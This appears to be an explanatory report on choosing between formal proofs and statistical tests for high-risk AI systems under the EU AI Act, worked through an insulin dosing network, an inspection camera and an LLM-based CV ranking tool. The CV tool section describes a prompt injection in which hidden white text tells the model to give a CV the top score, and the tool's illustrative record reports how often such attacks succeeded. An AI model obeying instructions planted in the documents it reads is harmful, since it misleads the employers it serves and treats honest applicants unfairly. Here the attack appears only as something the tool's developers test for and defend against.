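*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the three. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, with 66 activities for checking them. Each activity is either a "control", such as a documented procedure, or a "test", an empirical evaluation. The seven activities for technical robustness include stress testing, red teaming (attacks by a friendly team) and a way to hand control to a person. Formal proof is not among them and would fit neither category, since it is neither a procedure nor an empirical result.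 Buscemi and colleagues state that their list does not prescribe verification methods.

Their example shows how a checklist item can mislead. It is a system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Under "stress testing", the team reports running baseline models under heavy simulated traffic. This shows whether the software keeps up with the load, but not whether it still recognises an attack when the messages look slightly different. The team also tried synthetic attacks, which are listed under red teaming. A provider who only ran the load test could tick "stress testing" without having tested the system on any difficult input.

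### Eight questions for each property

The provider should answer the following questions for each property, in this order. The first three determine whether a proof is possible, and the rest determine whether it is worth the effort and what the tests must cover.

1. Can the provider state the property over a bounded domain? It needs a range for every input, a limit on the output and confidence that this limit is the right one. "The dose is zero below 70 mg/dL" meets these conditions. "The network recognises defects" does not, because anyone who could define a defect exactly would hardly need a network, as Bollig argued about pictures of dogs. Some requirements become provable if the provider rewrites them as a comparison between two answers, such as "the label stays the same in dimmer light".

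2. Can a current verifier handle the network? Size is a poor guide, as the competition results show. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe even uses a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The provider therefore has to try it on an early version, with an attack first and then a day or so with one or two verifiers.

3. Does the provider have the weights? Verifiers need them. This takes a minute to answer, so a provider without the weights can skip the trial and go straight to planning tests.

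4. What failure rate is tolerable, and can the provider run enough tests? By the sample-size rule, a claim of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and stricter claims take proportionally more. A provider who can't collect that many needs a proof, a safeguard outside the network or a more modest claim.

5. Does anybody gain by making the system fail? Random tests reveal little about a person who searches for the worst input, so the provider needs attacks or a proof.

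6. How severe is the harm? Severe harm justifies more work and usually more than one method. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a review of ways to certify machine learning which found that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. For mild harm, a proof may not be worth its cost. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that the time their approach takes limits its appeal to companies with no safety-critical property to verify.

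7. How often will the model, its arithmetic or its hardware change? New weights invalidate a proof, and the count of clean tests starts again. A verifier can recheck a small network in seconds, while collecting fresh test data may take months, so frequent retraining can favour proof. Changes in arithmetic matter because a proof may not cover the outputs that the device really computes. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers can solve this only with strong assumptions about the device, and that it helps greatly if the device always performs the same operations in the same order. A pump with one chip can do that, but a cloud service that spreads work over many processors often can't.

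8. Is representative test data available? Without it, the provider can't estimate a failure rate in use. A proof needs no test data, but the provider still needs measurements to decide how large a perturbation it should cover. A lack of data does not make a proof possible if the property can't be written down.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the provider has to test. Even if a proof is possible, the provider still needs to test accuracy, so in practice it chooses between tests alone and tests with some proofs.

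### Three systems

The table lists the answers to the questions for one property of each system. The inspection camera photographs metal parts at the end of a production line and accepts or rejects them. The recruitment tool sends CVs to another company's language model and ranks applicants by the scores the model returns. It uses an API, an interface that lets software send requests to the model without access to its weights.

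| Question | Insulin network: no dose below 70 mg/dL | Camera: a rejected part stays rejected in brighter or dimmer light | CV tool: a different name does not change who is shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain? | Yes, four inputs with known ranges | Only around individual photographs | Only for listed names in given CVs |
| Can verifiers handle it? | Almost certainly | Perhaps, if only the brightness varies | No |
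| Weights available? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerable failure rate, and enough tests? | 1 in 100,000 or lower; too few real low readings | 1 in 1,000 defective parts; enough for common defects | 1 in 1,000 CVs; enough |
| Adversary? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, some applicants |
| Harm? | Can be fatal | Depends on the part | Lost job, possible discrimination |
| Changes? | Retraining once a year, same chip | New lamps, parts and materials | Whenever the model's owner updates it |
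| Representative data? | Scarce for low readings | Good, except for rare defects | Past CVs from the same employers |
| Choice | Proof, then tests of the whole device | Tests, with a few local proofs | Tests, including attacks |

### The insulin network

The vancomycin network is a close comparison. It has five inputs and 192 hidden units, and Sirman and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check its dose limit. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) likewise combines a proof about a five-input dosing network with one about the whole system.

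The provider may not even need a verifier for the rule on low readings. Suppose the device rounds each input before the network sees it: glucose to whole mg/dL, its rate of change to 0.1 between −5 and 5 mg/dL per minute, active insulin to 0.1 units up to 20, and meals to whole grams up to 150. With glucose between 40 and 69, that makes

30 × 101 × 201 × 151 ≈ 92 million

combinations. At a million runs a second, a computer can try them all in about a minute and a half. If the dose is always zero, the provider has proved the rule for every low reading in the domain. If the computer reproduces the device's own arithmetic, the result covers rounding errors too. The rounding has to be part of the product, or the result says nothing about the values in between.

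If the network breaks a rule on some inputs, the provider can store those inputs separately. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified collision avoidance systems, in which a network replaces a large table of correct advice. They ran the network on every entry in the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a much smaller table, which the system consults first. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the combined system gave the right advice at every entry. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

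Their guarantee covers only the entries. Other researchers built an earlier version that also covered the values in between. They divided part of the domain into 304,000 boxes, ran a verifier on each, and stored every box for which the verifier could not confirm the advice. An inconclusive result therefore takes up some memory but doesn't prevent the provider from selling the system.

The rule on low readings doesn't need a table, since one line of code outside the network can block the dose. A table would be more useful for a requirement that the network never exceed an older algorithm's dose by more than a set margin, but the provider should check its size first. Glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL give about 1.1 billion combinations. If the network exceeded the margin on 1% of them, the table would have 11 million entries and could easily take more memory than the 3,500 Kb that the old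 algorithm needed in the pilot trial. The provider would then have to retrain the network until far fewer exceptions remained, or allow a wider margin.

The code around the network, including the blocking rule, needs its own proofs. In *GlucOS* (2024), a project on secure automated insulin delivery, the developers rewrote their code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and found and fixed nine bugs.

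Other properties of the same device need tests. Sirman and colleagues trained the vancomycin network on simulated records of 50 patients and did not evaluate how well it treats patients, because they only wanted to demonstrate the method. The provider of the insulin device has to evaluate this, because a network can satisfy a limit on overdoses and still give too little of a drug.

Whether glucose stays in range overnight depends on the wearer's body, and the *GlucOS* developers point out that its true state is unknown while the device runs. A simulator can help. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) simulates an adolescent who eats two to five meals a day and checks whether glucose would pass a limit for different meal times and sizes. Its results hold with 95% confidence, though it leaves regions of meal times and sizes as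 unknown if they are smaller than a set threshold. The confidence applies to the simulated patient, so the provider still needs a trial to find out how far real wearers differ.

The choice would change if the network read the last 24 hours of glucose at five-minute intervals. With 288 inputs, nobody could try every combination, and a verifier might be able to check only small regions around recorded days. The provider would then rely more on the blocking rule and on tests. If the device instead retrained a small network for each wearer, the case for formal verification would be stronger. No wearer will produce 300,000 low readings to test on, but a verifier could check each new set of weights before the device uses it.

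### The inspection camera

The camera's main requirement is that it finds defects, and nobody can write that as a formula, so the provider has to test. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 parts a day, one in 200 is defective, and the provider accepts that the camera misses one defective part in 1,000. To show that the camera meets this limit, the provider has to test it on 3,000 defective parts without a miss. Collecting them takes about 60 days of production if inspectors check every part by hand. It may take longer, because defects from one worn tool look alike and shouldn't count as independent.

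Rare defects are much harder to test. If one defect in 100 is a hairline crack, the factory produces one every two days, and collecting 3,000 would take more than 16 years. After a year, the provider would have about 180, enough to claim a miss rate below about 1.7% if the camera found them all. A verifier wouldn't help, because the provider can't define a crack for it either. The provider could make cracks in scrap parts, although artificial cracks may be easier to see than real ones. The provider should report the rate for cracks separately.

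False alerts and missed detections also need separate thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a shop that accepts false alerts to catch most shoplifters. A factory may likewise accept having a worker recheck 100 good parts a day if the camera then misses fewer defects.

A proof can cover some changes in lighting. If the lamp gets 10% brighter, a pixel with a value of 200 on the 256-step scale rises by 20 steps, far more than the one or two steps that many image proofs cover. To handle this, the provider can add a layer in front of the network that multiplies the stored photograph by one number between 0.9 and 1.1, so the verifier has a single input to split. Allowing every pixel to change by 20 steps independently would make the property much too strict, because it would include patterns that no lamp could produce. One of the competition's benchmarks also puts an image generator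 in front of the network, so that five numbers, including the distance to a car, determine the whole picture.

The proof holds only for that photograph and that formula. An ageing lamp may also change colour or cast different shadows, so the provider should still photograph the same parts under old and new lamps. Image size is another limit, because a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million values, while most image networks in the competition took fewer than 13,000 as input. The largest input had 1.2 million values, but that benchmark had only six cases. An object detection benchmark used images of 52 by 52 pixels and a much smaller network in place of the detector's main part. The provider could crop the photographs to the area that matters, or stop after the day's trial and record that the verifier got no result.

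The severity of a missed defect affects how many checks the factory needs more than it affects the choice between proof and tests. A missed scratch on a decorative panel annoys a customer, but a missed crack in a brake disc could kill someone, so the factory should add a second inspection for brake discs that works differently, such as ultrasound. If the camera misses one crack in 100 and ultrasound misses one in 1,000, together they miss one in 100,000, provided that the cracks the camera misses are no harder for ultrasound to detect than the others.

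Attacks are a low priority unless somebody profits from bad parts getting through, such as a supplier paid for each accepted part. In that case, the provider should test whether paint, polish or a change in position can hide a defect. The provider would need proof for the main decision only if it changed the design. For example, if ordinary software measured six dimensions of each part and a small network made the decision from those measurements, rules such as "reject any hole wider than 10.2 mm" could be proved for every possible input.

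### The CV tool

The recruitment company doesn't have the model's weights, and no current verifier could handle a commercial language model. The company could list 50 names and try each of them in a given CV. This would prove whether any of those names changes that CV's score, provided the model always returned the same score for the same text. Models reached through an API often don't, so even trying every name counts as testing rather than verification.

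The company first sets its threshold, which allows a name change to alter the shortlisting decision for at most one CV in 1,000. It then takes 3,000 CVs, changes the name in each and compares the results. It sends each original CV twice, because the model's randomness alone will move some applicants on or off the shortlist. That makes 9,000 requests, which cost €90 at one cent each.

Suppose the new name changes the outcome for 12 of the 3,000 applicants. The estimated rate is 0.4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.65%, so the tool fails. If repeating the original CV changes the outcome almost as often, the company should first reduce the randomness, for instance by averaging several scores. The direction of the changes also matters. If ten applicants dropped off the shortlist when they got a name common in one ethnic group, and only two moved onto it, chance alone would produce a split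 at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The company would then have reason to suspect discrimination, even if it had set a threshold that the tool met.

The company should also test layout and wording. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5–20% of cases. The same CV might get a different score in two columns than in one.

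Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for systems whose weights are unavailable. In their framework, an authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the permitted perturbations. Levy and Katz's method RoMA then creates many randomly altered versions of an input and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would exceed a limit. On small aircraft networks, the results were within 1% of exact calculations.

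The method suits the CV tool less well than it seems to. It needs confidence values, which an API may not provide. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that these values do not always follow a normal distribution, for example when a language model receives text with typing errors. For a threshold of one in 1,000, counting changed outcomes is simpler and assumes less. Their certificate also does not cover malicious attacks, and some applicants have a strong motive to manipulate the tool.

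An applicant can use white text on a white background to hide an instruction telling the model to give the CV the highest score. Random tests would almost never include this, so the company needs people who try to cheat the tool in many ways. It can also block the easiest attack by using ordinary software to turn each CV into an image and read back only the visible text, although visible instructions would still reach the model.

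The company doesn't control when the model changes. It should use a fixed version if the API offers one, and repeat the tests before moving to another. If it rewrites its instructions to the model after seeing the test results, it needs new CVs for the next test. Past hiring decisions are a poor standard for accuracy, because the tool could match them by repeating the employers' prejudices. Independent ratings of the same CVs by several recruiters would be a better standard.

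Running an openly available model on its own servers would give the company the weights and control over updates. The company could then use gradient-based attacks, but it still couldn't prove anything useful about the model. Splitting the system would help more. The language model could fill in a form with each applicant's years of experience, qualifications and languages, and a small network could calculate the score from the form. The company could then prove that more experience never lowers the score. The name would not be on the form, so it could affect the score only by changing how the model filled in the other fields. The company could test for that by changing the name on an application and checking which fields change.

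### Does a checklist hide judgement?

Two careful teams could answer the eight questions differently for the same product, especially those on the tolerable failure rate and the severity of harm. A completed list might then make one team's opinion look like the result of a calculation.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns AI Act requirements into automatic checks, uses a formula for the robustness threshold:

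threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims in its documentation that the network keeps the right label for 97% of perturbed inputs, and tolerates a drop of four points, the result is 93%. If the floor is 95%, the threshold is the higher figure, 95%. A program can check the arithmetic, but people chose every number in it, so the subjectivity is, in the paper's words, "surfaced and made auditable, not eliminated".

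This is a fair answer to the objection, since an assessor can dispute a stated number more easily than an unstated impression. But a provider can lower its own threshold to the floor by claiming less, and many high-risk uses have no published floor. An assessor should therefore spend more time on where the floor came from than on the formula's result.

Answering the questions also won't uncover a property that nobody wrote down, such as one about age at the recruitment company. Someone outside the development team should therefore compare the list of properties with the risk analysis before anyone chooses a method.

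### Will providers pick the easier method?

Some teams will choose the easier method, and often that is fine, because the Act doesn't require a proof and good tests are enough for a modest claim. Sometimes the proof is easier than testing, as it is for the rule on low readings.

Choosing the easier method is a problem if the evidence doesn't reach the threshold, or if the provider adjusts the problem to suit the method. Fixing the domain, the perturbation and the tolerable rate before the first trial stops a provider from shrinking the perturbation until a proof succeeds. But a provider that wants to avoid a proof can still choose a larger network than it needs and report that verifiers can't handle it. So the provider should also have to show how a small network performed on the same task. If the small network was nearly as accurate and a verifier could handle it, the provider needs a good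 reason for shipping the large one.

A trial of a verifier should have a fixed budget and a written result, because "not feasible" can otherwise mean that nobody tried. An inconclusive result after a day of real effort is a good reason to test instead.

These precautions depend on somebody checking them. A notified body can ask for the small network's results or rerun the tests. Under internal control, which applies to the CV tool, nobody outside the company does so before the sale. The objection is strongest in that case, and the questions alone don't resolve it. The company can at least give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date.

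## Recording the justification for a conformity assessment

The recruitment company can't prove anything useful about its language model, so it relies on tests. Because the company assesses its own tool, the first outsider to ask why it chose testing may be an inspector from a market surveillance authority, years after the engineers who made the decision have left. The inspector will then have to rely on the engineers' written record.

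### Documentation duties in the AI Act

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 11* requires the documentation to show that the system complies with Section 2 and to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". The insulin device needs only one set of documentation for both the AI Act and medical device law.

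The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points. Point 2(g) is mostly about what the provider did and found. It covers the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the test logs, and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A provider could comply with this point by writing a thorough report on a badly chosen test.

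Three other points come closer to the choice of method:

- Point 2(b) requires the rationale and assumptions behind key design choices, and any trade-offs between the technical solutions for meeting Section 2. A provider that ships a large network instead of a small one that a verifier could handle has made such a trade-off. It is less clear whether choosing a test over a proof counts, because that changes the evidence and not the system.
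- Point 4 requires the provider to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate. For example, the provider of AESIA's promotion system would have to defend its use of AUC.
- Point 7 requires a list of the harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of the solutions adopted instead. For robustness, providers have no harmonised standard to apply yet, so they need to write this description.

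None of the nine points requires the provider to name the methods it rejected. AESIA's documentation list leaves them out too.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system documented in written policies, procedures and instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, these include techniques for verifying the design. They also include the tests to run before, during and after development, how often to run them, and how the provider will comply where it does not fully apply harmonised standards. These rules apply to the whole company, so they are a good place to explain how engineers should choose between proofs and tests. The justification record then shows how the engineers applied the rules to one system.

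Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, the notified body's decisions and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. It does not list the weights, the verifier or the test data. Nobody can recheck a proof without the weights, so the provider should keep them with the exact version of the verifier. Test data can be harder to keep. The recruitment company would need a good reason under data protection law to store thousands of real CVs for ten years, and may have to keep only the scores, the counts and an anonymised sample.

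Smaller firms can use a simplified form for the Annex IV information, which the Commission has to provide and notified bodies must accept. The amendment extended this option, previously limited to small and medium-sized enterprises with fewer than 250 employees, to small mid-caps with fewer than 750. Both groups must also stay under financial limits. The form still has to cover every element of Annex IV, so even a very small company has to explain its trade-offs, though perhaps briefly. The amended Article 17 likewise adapts the quality management system to the provider's size but keeps "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required".

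### Quality management standards

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard for providers' quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act and that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

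CEN-CENELEC's public draft *prEN 18286* (2025) contains the most direct duty to justify a method. It lets a provider show compliance through harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions. A provider who uses other standards or its own solutions must "document and justify the measures used" and include objective evidence that the system meets each requirement. As long as robustness has no harmonised standard or common specification, this duty applies to every proof and stress test used for Article 15. The provider should check the published version before citing a clause, because the wording may have changed.

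The draft requires test plans to include methods and numerical limits for accepting results, and to describe test conditions so that others can reproduce them. The system's requirements must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflicts, which is close to the definition of a property in formal verification.

The draft uses "verification" to mean confirming with objective evidence that a system meets specified requirements, whether through tests, alternative calculations or document reviews. This can cause misunderstandings, because if a record states only that a property was "verified", the reader can't tell whether somebody proved it, tested it or discussed it. Validation also checks that the requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. Proving that the insulin dose is zero below 70 mg/dL is verification, while asking doctors whether 70 is the right limit is part of validation.

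An annex to the draft shows which parts of the Act the standard would cover. For Article 11, the standard would cover only the first sentence, which requires the documentation to exist before the sale and to stay up to date. Following the standard therefore gives a company no presumption that its documentation is good enough or that its system is robust.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes a control requiring organisations to define and document their verification and validation measures and specify criteria for using them. A written rule on when engineers should attempt a proof would fit well under this control. Organisations also have to justify each control they include or leave out. CEN-CENELEC adapted several clauses of the draft from ISO/IEC 42001 but tied the objectives to legal requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a presumption of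 conformity with the AI Act.

### Older practice in safety engineering

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, already requires engineers to explain why they left out a method. Part 3, which covers software, lists techniques for each stage of development and grades how strongly it recommends them at each of four safety integrity levels. A team that does not use a highly recommended technique should give its reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor. The standard highly recommends formal proof only at the strictest level.

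The AI Act has no such list, so providers don't have to explain why they departed from a default method. A company can set its own defaults in its quality management system. For example, it could make formal verification the default for any severe-harm property of a network with fewer than 20 numerical inputs. An engineer who wanted only to test such a property would then have to write down why, and a colleague would have to agree.

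In aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the main airborne software standard, DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis instead of some tests. The method has to be sound, and the developers have to justify every assumption and still run some tests on the target computer. If they analyse the source code, they also have to show that the property holds for the compiled program. The same problem arises when engineers prove a property of a neural network in one format and ship the network in another.

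Under DO-178C, the applicant also describes its methods in a plan, normally early enough for the authority to object, and writes a summary at the end that explains any departures from the plan. A provider under the AI Act can do the same without adopting the rest of the standard.

The AMLAS method from the University of York is specific to machine learning. It has six stages, from defining the scope of the safety argument to deploying the model, and each produces evidence and part of a written argument. In the verification stage, developers can use tests or formal verification, and they keep a log explaining how they verified the model.

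AMLAS arguments use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its evidence and shows the context, assumptions and justifications. For the CV tool, the top claim might be that changing an applicant's name does not change who is shortlisted. If the company adds code that removes names before the CV reaches the model, a proof about the code would support the claim for names it removes, and tests would support the claim for names it misses. The diagram makes it easy to spot a claim without evidence. But it can also make a weak argument look orderly, and the notation does not prevent a company from leaving out an unwelcome test result.

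### The fields of a justification record

The table lists the fields that a record needs, the closest points of Annex IV, and when the provider should write each field.

| Field | What the provider writes | Annex IV | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Version of the system, its model and its main software | 1(a), 1(c) | Before testing |
| Domain of use | Permitted inputs, users and conditions | 1(a), 3 | Before testing |
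| Properties | Each requirement in a form that can be true or false, and who reviewed the list | 2(b) | Before testing |
| Methods considered | Every method the team discussed for each property | 2(b), by analogy | Before testing |
| Method chosen and why | The method, and what makes it suitable for this property | 2(g), 7 | Before testing |
| Methods rejected and why | The reason, and the result of any trial | 2(b), by analogy | Before testing; trial results afterwards |
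| Thresholds fixed beforehand | Metric, limit, sample size and permitted failures | 2(g), 4 | Before testing |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the evidence to count | 2(b) | Before testing, then updated |
| Tool and arithmetic | Verifier or test software, settings, hardware and number format | 1(e), 2(a), 2(c) | Before testing |
| Results | Passes, failures, inconclusive results and abandoned runs, for every version | 2(g) | After testing |
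| Remaining risk | Failures that the evidence does not rule out | 3, 5 | After testing |
| Triggers for review | Changes or events that reopen the decision | 2(f), 6, 9 | Before release |
| Sign-off | Names, roles, dates and signatures | 2(g) | After each part |

The two fields marked "by analogy" go beyond what Annex IV clearly requires. They matter most when the provider has no proof, because an assessor can't judge the decision to go without one unless they know the alternatives.

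Annex IV requires signatures only on test reports. The provider should also sign the verifier's output and the plan, because the person who chose the properties may not be the person who ran the verifier.

The record belongs in the system's technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's draft treats the quality management documentation as common to all the provider's systems, so a decision about one tool doesn't belong there. A few pages are enough if the record refers to logs and reports stored elsewhere. Each log and report should have an identifier so that a reader can tell which test run produced which number.

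### A worked record for the CV tool

All the figures, dates and results in this record are illustrative. It follows a first test in which a new name changed the outcome for 12 of 3,000 applicants. The company then changed the tool so that ordinary code replaces the applicant's name, as typed into the application form, with "Applicant" throughout the CV. The tool also stores the score for each text and reuses it if the same text comes back.

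| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | CV ranking tool 2.1. It replaces 2.0, which the company never sold. The language model is a fixed version dated 12 January 2027, which the tool reaches through its owner's API. |
| Domain of use | CVs in German or English, up to four pages, for office jobs at employers in Germany and Austria. Since 2 June 2027, one-column CVs only. A recruiter reads all others without a ranking. |
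| Properties | P1: a different name does not change whether an applicant is shortlisted. P2: a different layout or font does not change it. P3: hidden text does not put an applicant on the shortlist. An employment lawyer and two works councils compared the list with the risk analysis and added P2. |
| Methods considered | P1: formal verification of the language model, trying every listed name on each CV, proof of the name-replacement code, and paired tests. P2: paired tests. P3: attacks by human testers. |
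| Method chosen and why | P1: proof of the name-replacement code, because the code is short and the rule is exact, and paired tests of the whole tool, because the code misses nicknames and e-mail addresses. P2: paired tests, because no exact rule links layout to score. P3: attacks, because applicants gain by cheating and random tests would rarely include a hidden instruction. |
| Methods rejected and why | Formal verification of the language model: the company does not have the weights, and no current verifier could prove P1 for a commercial language model even with them. Trying all 50 listed names on each CV: this would show nothing about the next applicant's CV. A different design, in which the model fills in a form and a small network calculates the score: a verifier could then prove that more experience never lowers the score, but the design agreed with recruiters on 71% of 400 CVs, compared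 with 78% for the present one. The company will repeat this trial for version 3. |
| Thresholds fixed beforehand | Plan of 3 May 2027. P1: at most one change in 1,000 CVs with 95% confidence, so 8,000 CVs with no more than three changes. P2: at most one in 100, so 1,500 CVs with no more than eight changes. P3: no success in 300 attempts with hidden text. |
| Assumptions | Past applications resemble future ones. The 50 names represent the groups that apply. The model's owner does not alter the fixed version. |
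| Tool and arithmetic | Dafny for the proof, which concerns text and involves no rounding. The model runs on its owner's computers, whose arithmetic the company does not know, and can score the same text differently each time. The archive contains the test scripts and a log of every request. |
| Results | Version 2.0, P1: failed, with 12 changes in 3,000 CVs. Ten of them removed an applicant from the shortlist. Sending the same CV twice changed the outcome for nine. Version 2.1, name-replacement code: proved. P1: passed, with two changes in 8,000 new CVs (upper bound 0.08%). P2: inconclusive, with 11 changes in 1,500 (0.7%, upper bound 1.2%). The company then restricted the tool to one-column CVs and tested fonts and spacing on 1,500 new ones: passed, with four changes (upper bound 0.6%). P3: failed in the first round, with 37 successes in 300 attempts. The company added a step that reads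 back only visible text, and none of 300 new attempts succeeded. |
| Remaining risk | A first score is partly chance, which the stored score hides but does not remove. Visible instructions to the model worked in five of 40 attempts, so the tool now marks such CVs for a recruiter. Schools, clubs and languages can reveal an applicant's origin, and no property covers them. |
| Triggers for review | A new model version, any change to the instructions the model receives, a new language, country or type of job, a complaint of discrimination that the company cannot explain, or 12 months since the last review. |
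| Sign-off | Plan: head of testing, 3 May 2027. Results: head of testing, 14 June 2027. Decision to release: head of compliance, who receives no sales bonus, 21 June 2027. |

The company explains why it has no proof of the network, proves a rule about the surrounding code, and limits its other claims to what the samples support. It never claims that its tests are as good as a proof. With two changes in 8,000 tests, the upper bound on the rate of changes is about 6.3 divided by 8,000, or 0.08%.

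The record includes the works councils because CEN-CENELEC's draft uses recruitment as its example of consultation. Under the draft, asking workers and their representatives is essential so that the provider knows which possible effects to investigate. The works councils' review added a property that the engineers had missed.

The record depends on an agreement with the model's owner. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to specify the necessary information, technical access and other assistance in a written agreement. The company should use this agreement to keep the fixed version available for a stated period and to require notice before the owner withdraws it. The agreement is unlikely to include access to the weights, but the company can record that it asked for them.

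### Questions an assessor would ask

The company's own assessor, or later an inspector, should ask these questions about the record:

1. Who chose one in 1,000, and why? If the tool ranks 200,000 applicants a year, the limit allows up to 200 outcomes to depend on a name.
2. How did the company choose the 50 names? A list of common German and Turkish names would reveal little about applicants with Nigerian or Vietnamese names.
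3. Do the 8,000 tests still match the domain? The company excluded two-column CVs partway through. If 1,200 of the 8,000 had two columns, 6,800 remain. With two changes among them, the upper bound is 0.093%, which still passes.
4. Who sends two-column CVs? If they are more common in one country or profession, the company may have moved a problem from the tool to the recruiters.
5. Did the company restrict the domain because the tool is unsuitable for those CVs, or because the test gave an unwelcome result? Either can be acceptable, but the record should state which.
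6. Why is chance in the first score acceptable? Version 2.0 gave a different outcome for nine of 3,000 identical CVs. That is 0.3%, three times the limit for a change of name.
7. Was the trial of the alternative design fair? A difference of seven points on 400 CVs could be partly chance, and the team may have spent months on one design and a week on the other.
8. Why does no property cover age, sex or disability? A gap of two years for childcare or illness could lower a score, whatever the applicant's name.
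9. Can somebody else repeat the P1 test today and get a similar result?

The record already describes the weaknesses behind questions 6 and 8. The company needs a reason for accepting them, such as evidence that recruiters working without the tool are less consistent. If the company has none, the assessor should send the tool back, even though the tool passed every final test.

An assessor of the insulin device would instead ask mostly about the proof, including whether the verified network is the one in the pump, whether the domain includes every reading the sensor can produce, and whether a second tool confirmed the result. The record should also state that the provider offers the weights to the notified body.

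### Reasons written after the results

Article 11 allows a team to train a network, run whatever tests it knows, and write the reasons in the week before release, because the documentation only has to exist before the system goes on the market. Article 9 is stricter about metrics and thresholds, which the provider has to define before testing.

A written justification can miss a serious hazard if the people preparing it assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A few years earlier, contractors had compiled a safety case, a written argument that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. They missed the fire hazard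 that the review blamed for the accident.

A provider may discover some reasons only after work begins, for instance when a verifier runs out of time or a test reveals an unexpected problem. The record should therefore keep the original plan unchanged and add dated entries below it, such as the restriction to one-column CVs on 2 June. A provider may also have to document an old decision, for instance when a significant design change brings a system already on sale under the new rules. It should then use the current date and state that it is reconstructing the reasons from memory and old files.

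Recording the reasons late weakens a test result more than a proof. A proof that the insulin dose is zero when glucose is below 70 mg/dL is just as valid if the engineer thought of the property after training, and anyone with the weights can check it. A test result means less if earlier versions failed and the record leaves them out. The date of the property still matters for a proof, because a provider can choose a property late because it happens to hold.

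CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to identify documents, for example by title, date and author, and to control their versions. Whoever approved the original, or another designated function with the relevant background, must also approve any changes. These rules prevent honest mistakes, such as testing against an outdated plan, but do little against a provider who wants to deceive, because whoever controls the archive can usually change its dates.

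An outside time stamp is harder to fake than the provider's own. The provider calculates a short code, called a hash, from the plan and sends it to a time-stamping service, which signs it together with the current time. The service receives only the hash, so the plan stays confidential. If anyone later changes a single character of the plan, its hash will no longer match the signed one. For a qualified time stamp, which comes from a supervised service, EU law presumes that the time is correct and the plan unchanged.

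A time stamp proves that a file existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The company could stamp five plans with different thresholds and later show the one that fits the results. It could also run the test privately and write the plan after seeing the outcome. A provider can make this harder by numbering its plans and including each plan's hash in the next, or by giving the plan to an outsider before the test. For the CV tool, the model owner's invoices would also help because they show how many requests the company sent and when. Thousands of requests in April would need an explanation if the plan for that test was dated 3 May.

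The Act allows fines for providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or authority that has requested it. A signed and dated record makes such cases easier to prove, because the signer can't later claim that the decision was a misunderstanding. It also protects an engineer who recommended more testing and was overruled, if the record includes the objection.

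A time stamp doesn't show that the reasons are good, because a company could date and sign a plan that tests the wrong property on the wrong CVs, then archive it for ten years. A fluent explanation is not much evidence either, since a language model can write one for any method in seconds. An assessor with limited time should first read the properties, the rejected methods and the failed runs, and then repeat one result. For a proof, that means running a checker on the stored network. For the CV tool, it means sending a few hundred CVs through the fixed model version. If the owner no longer offers that version, the assessor can only check the logs.
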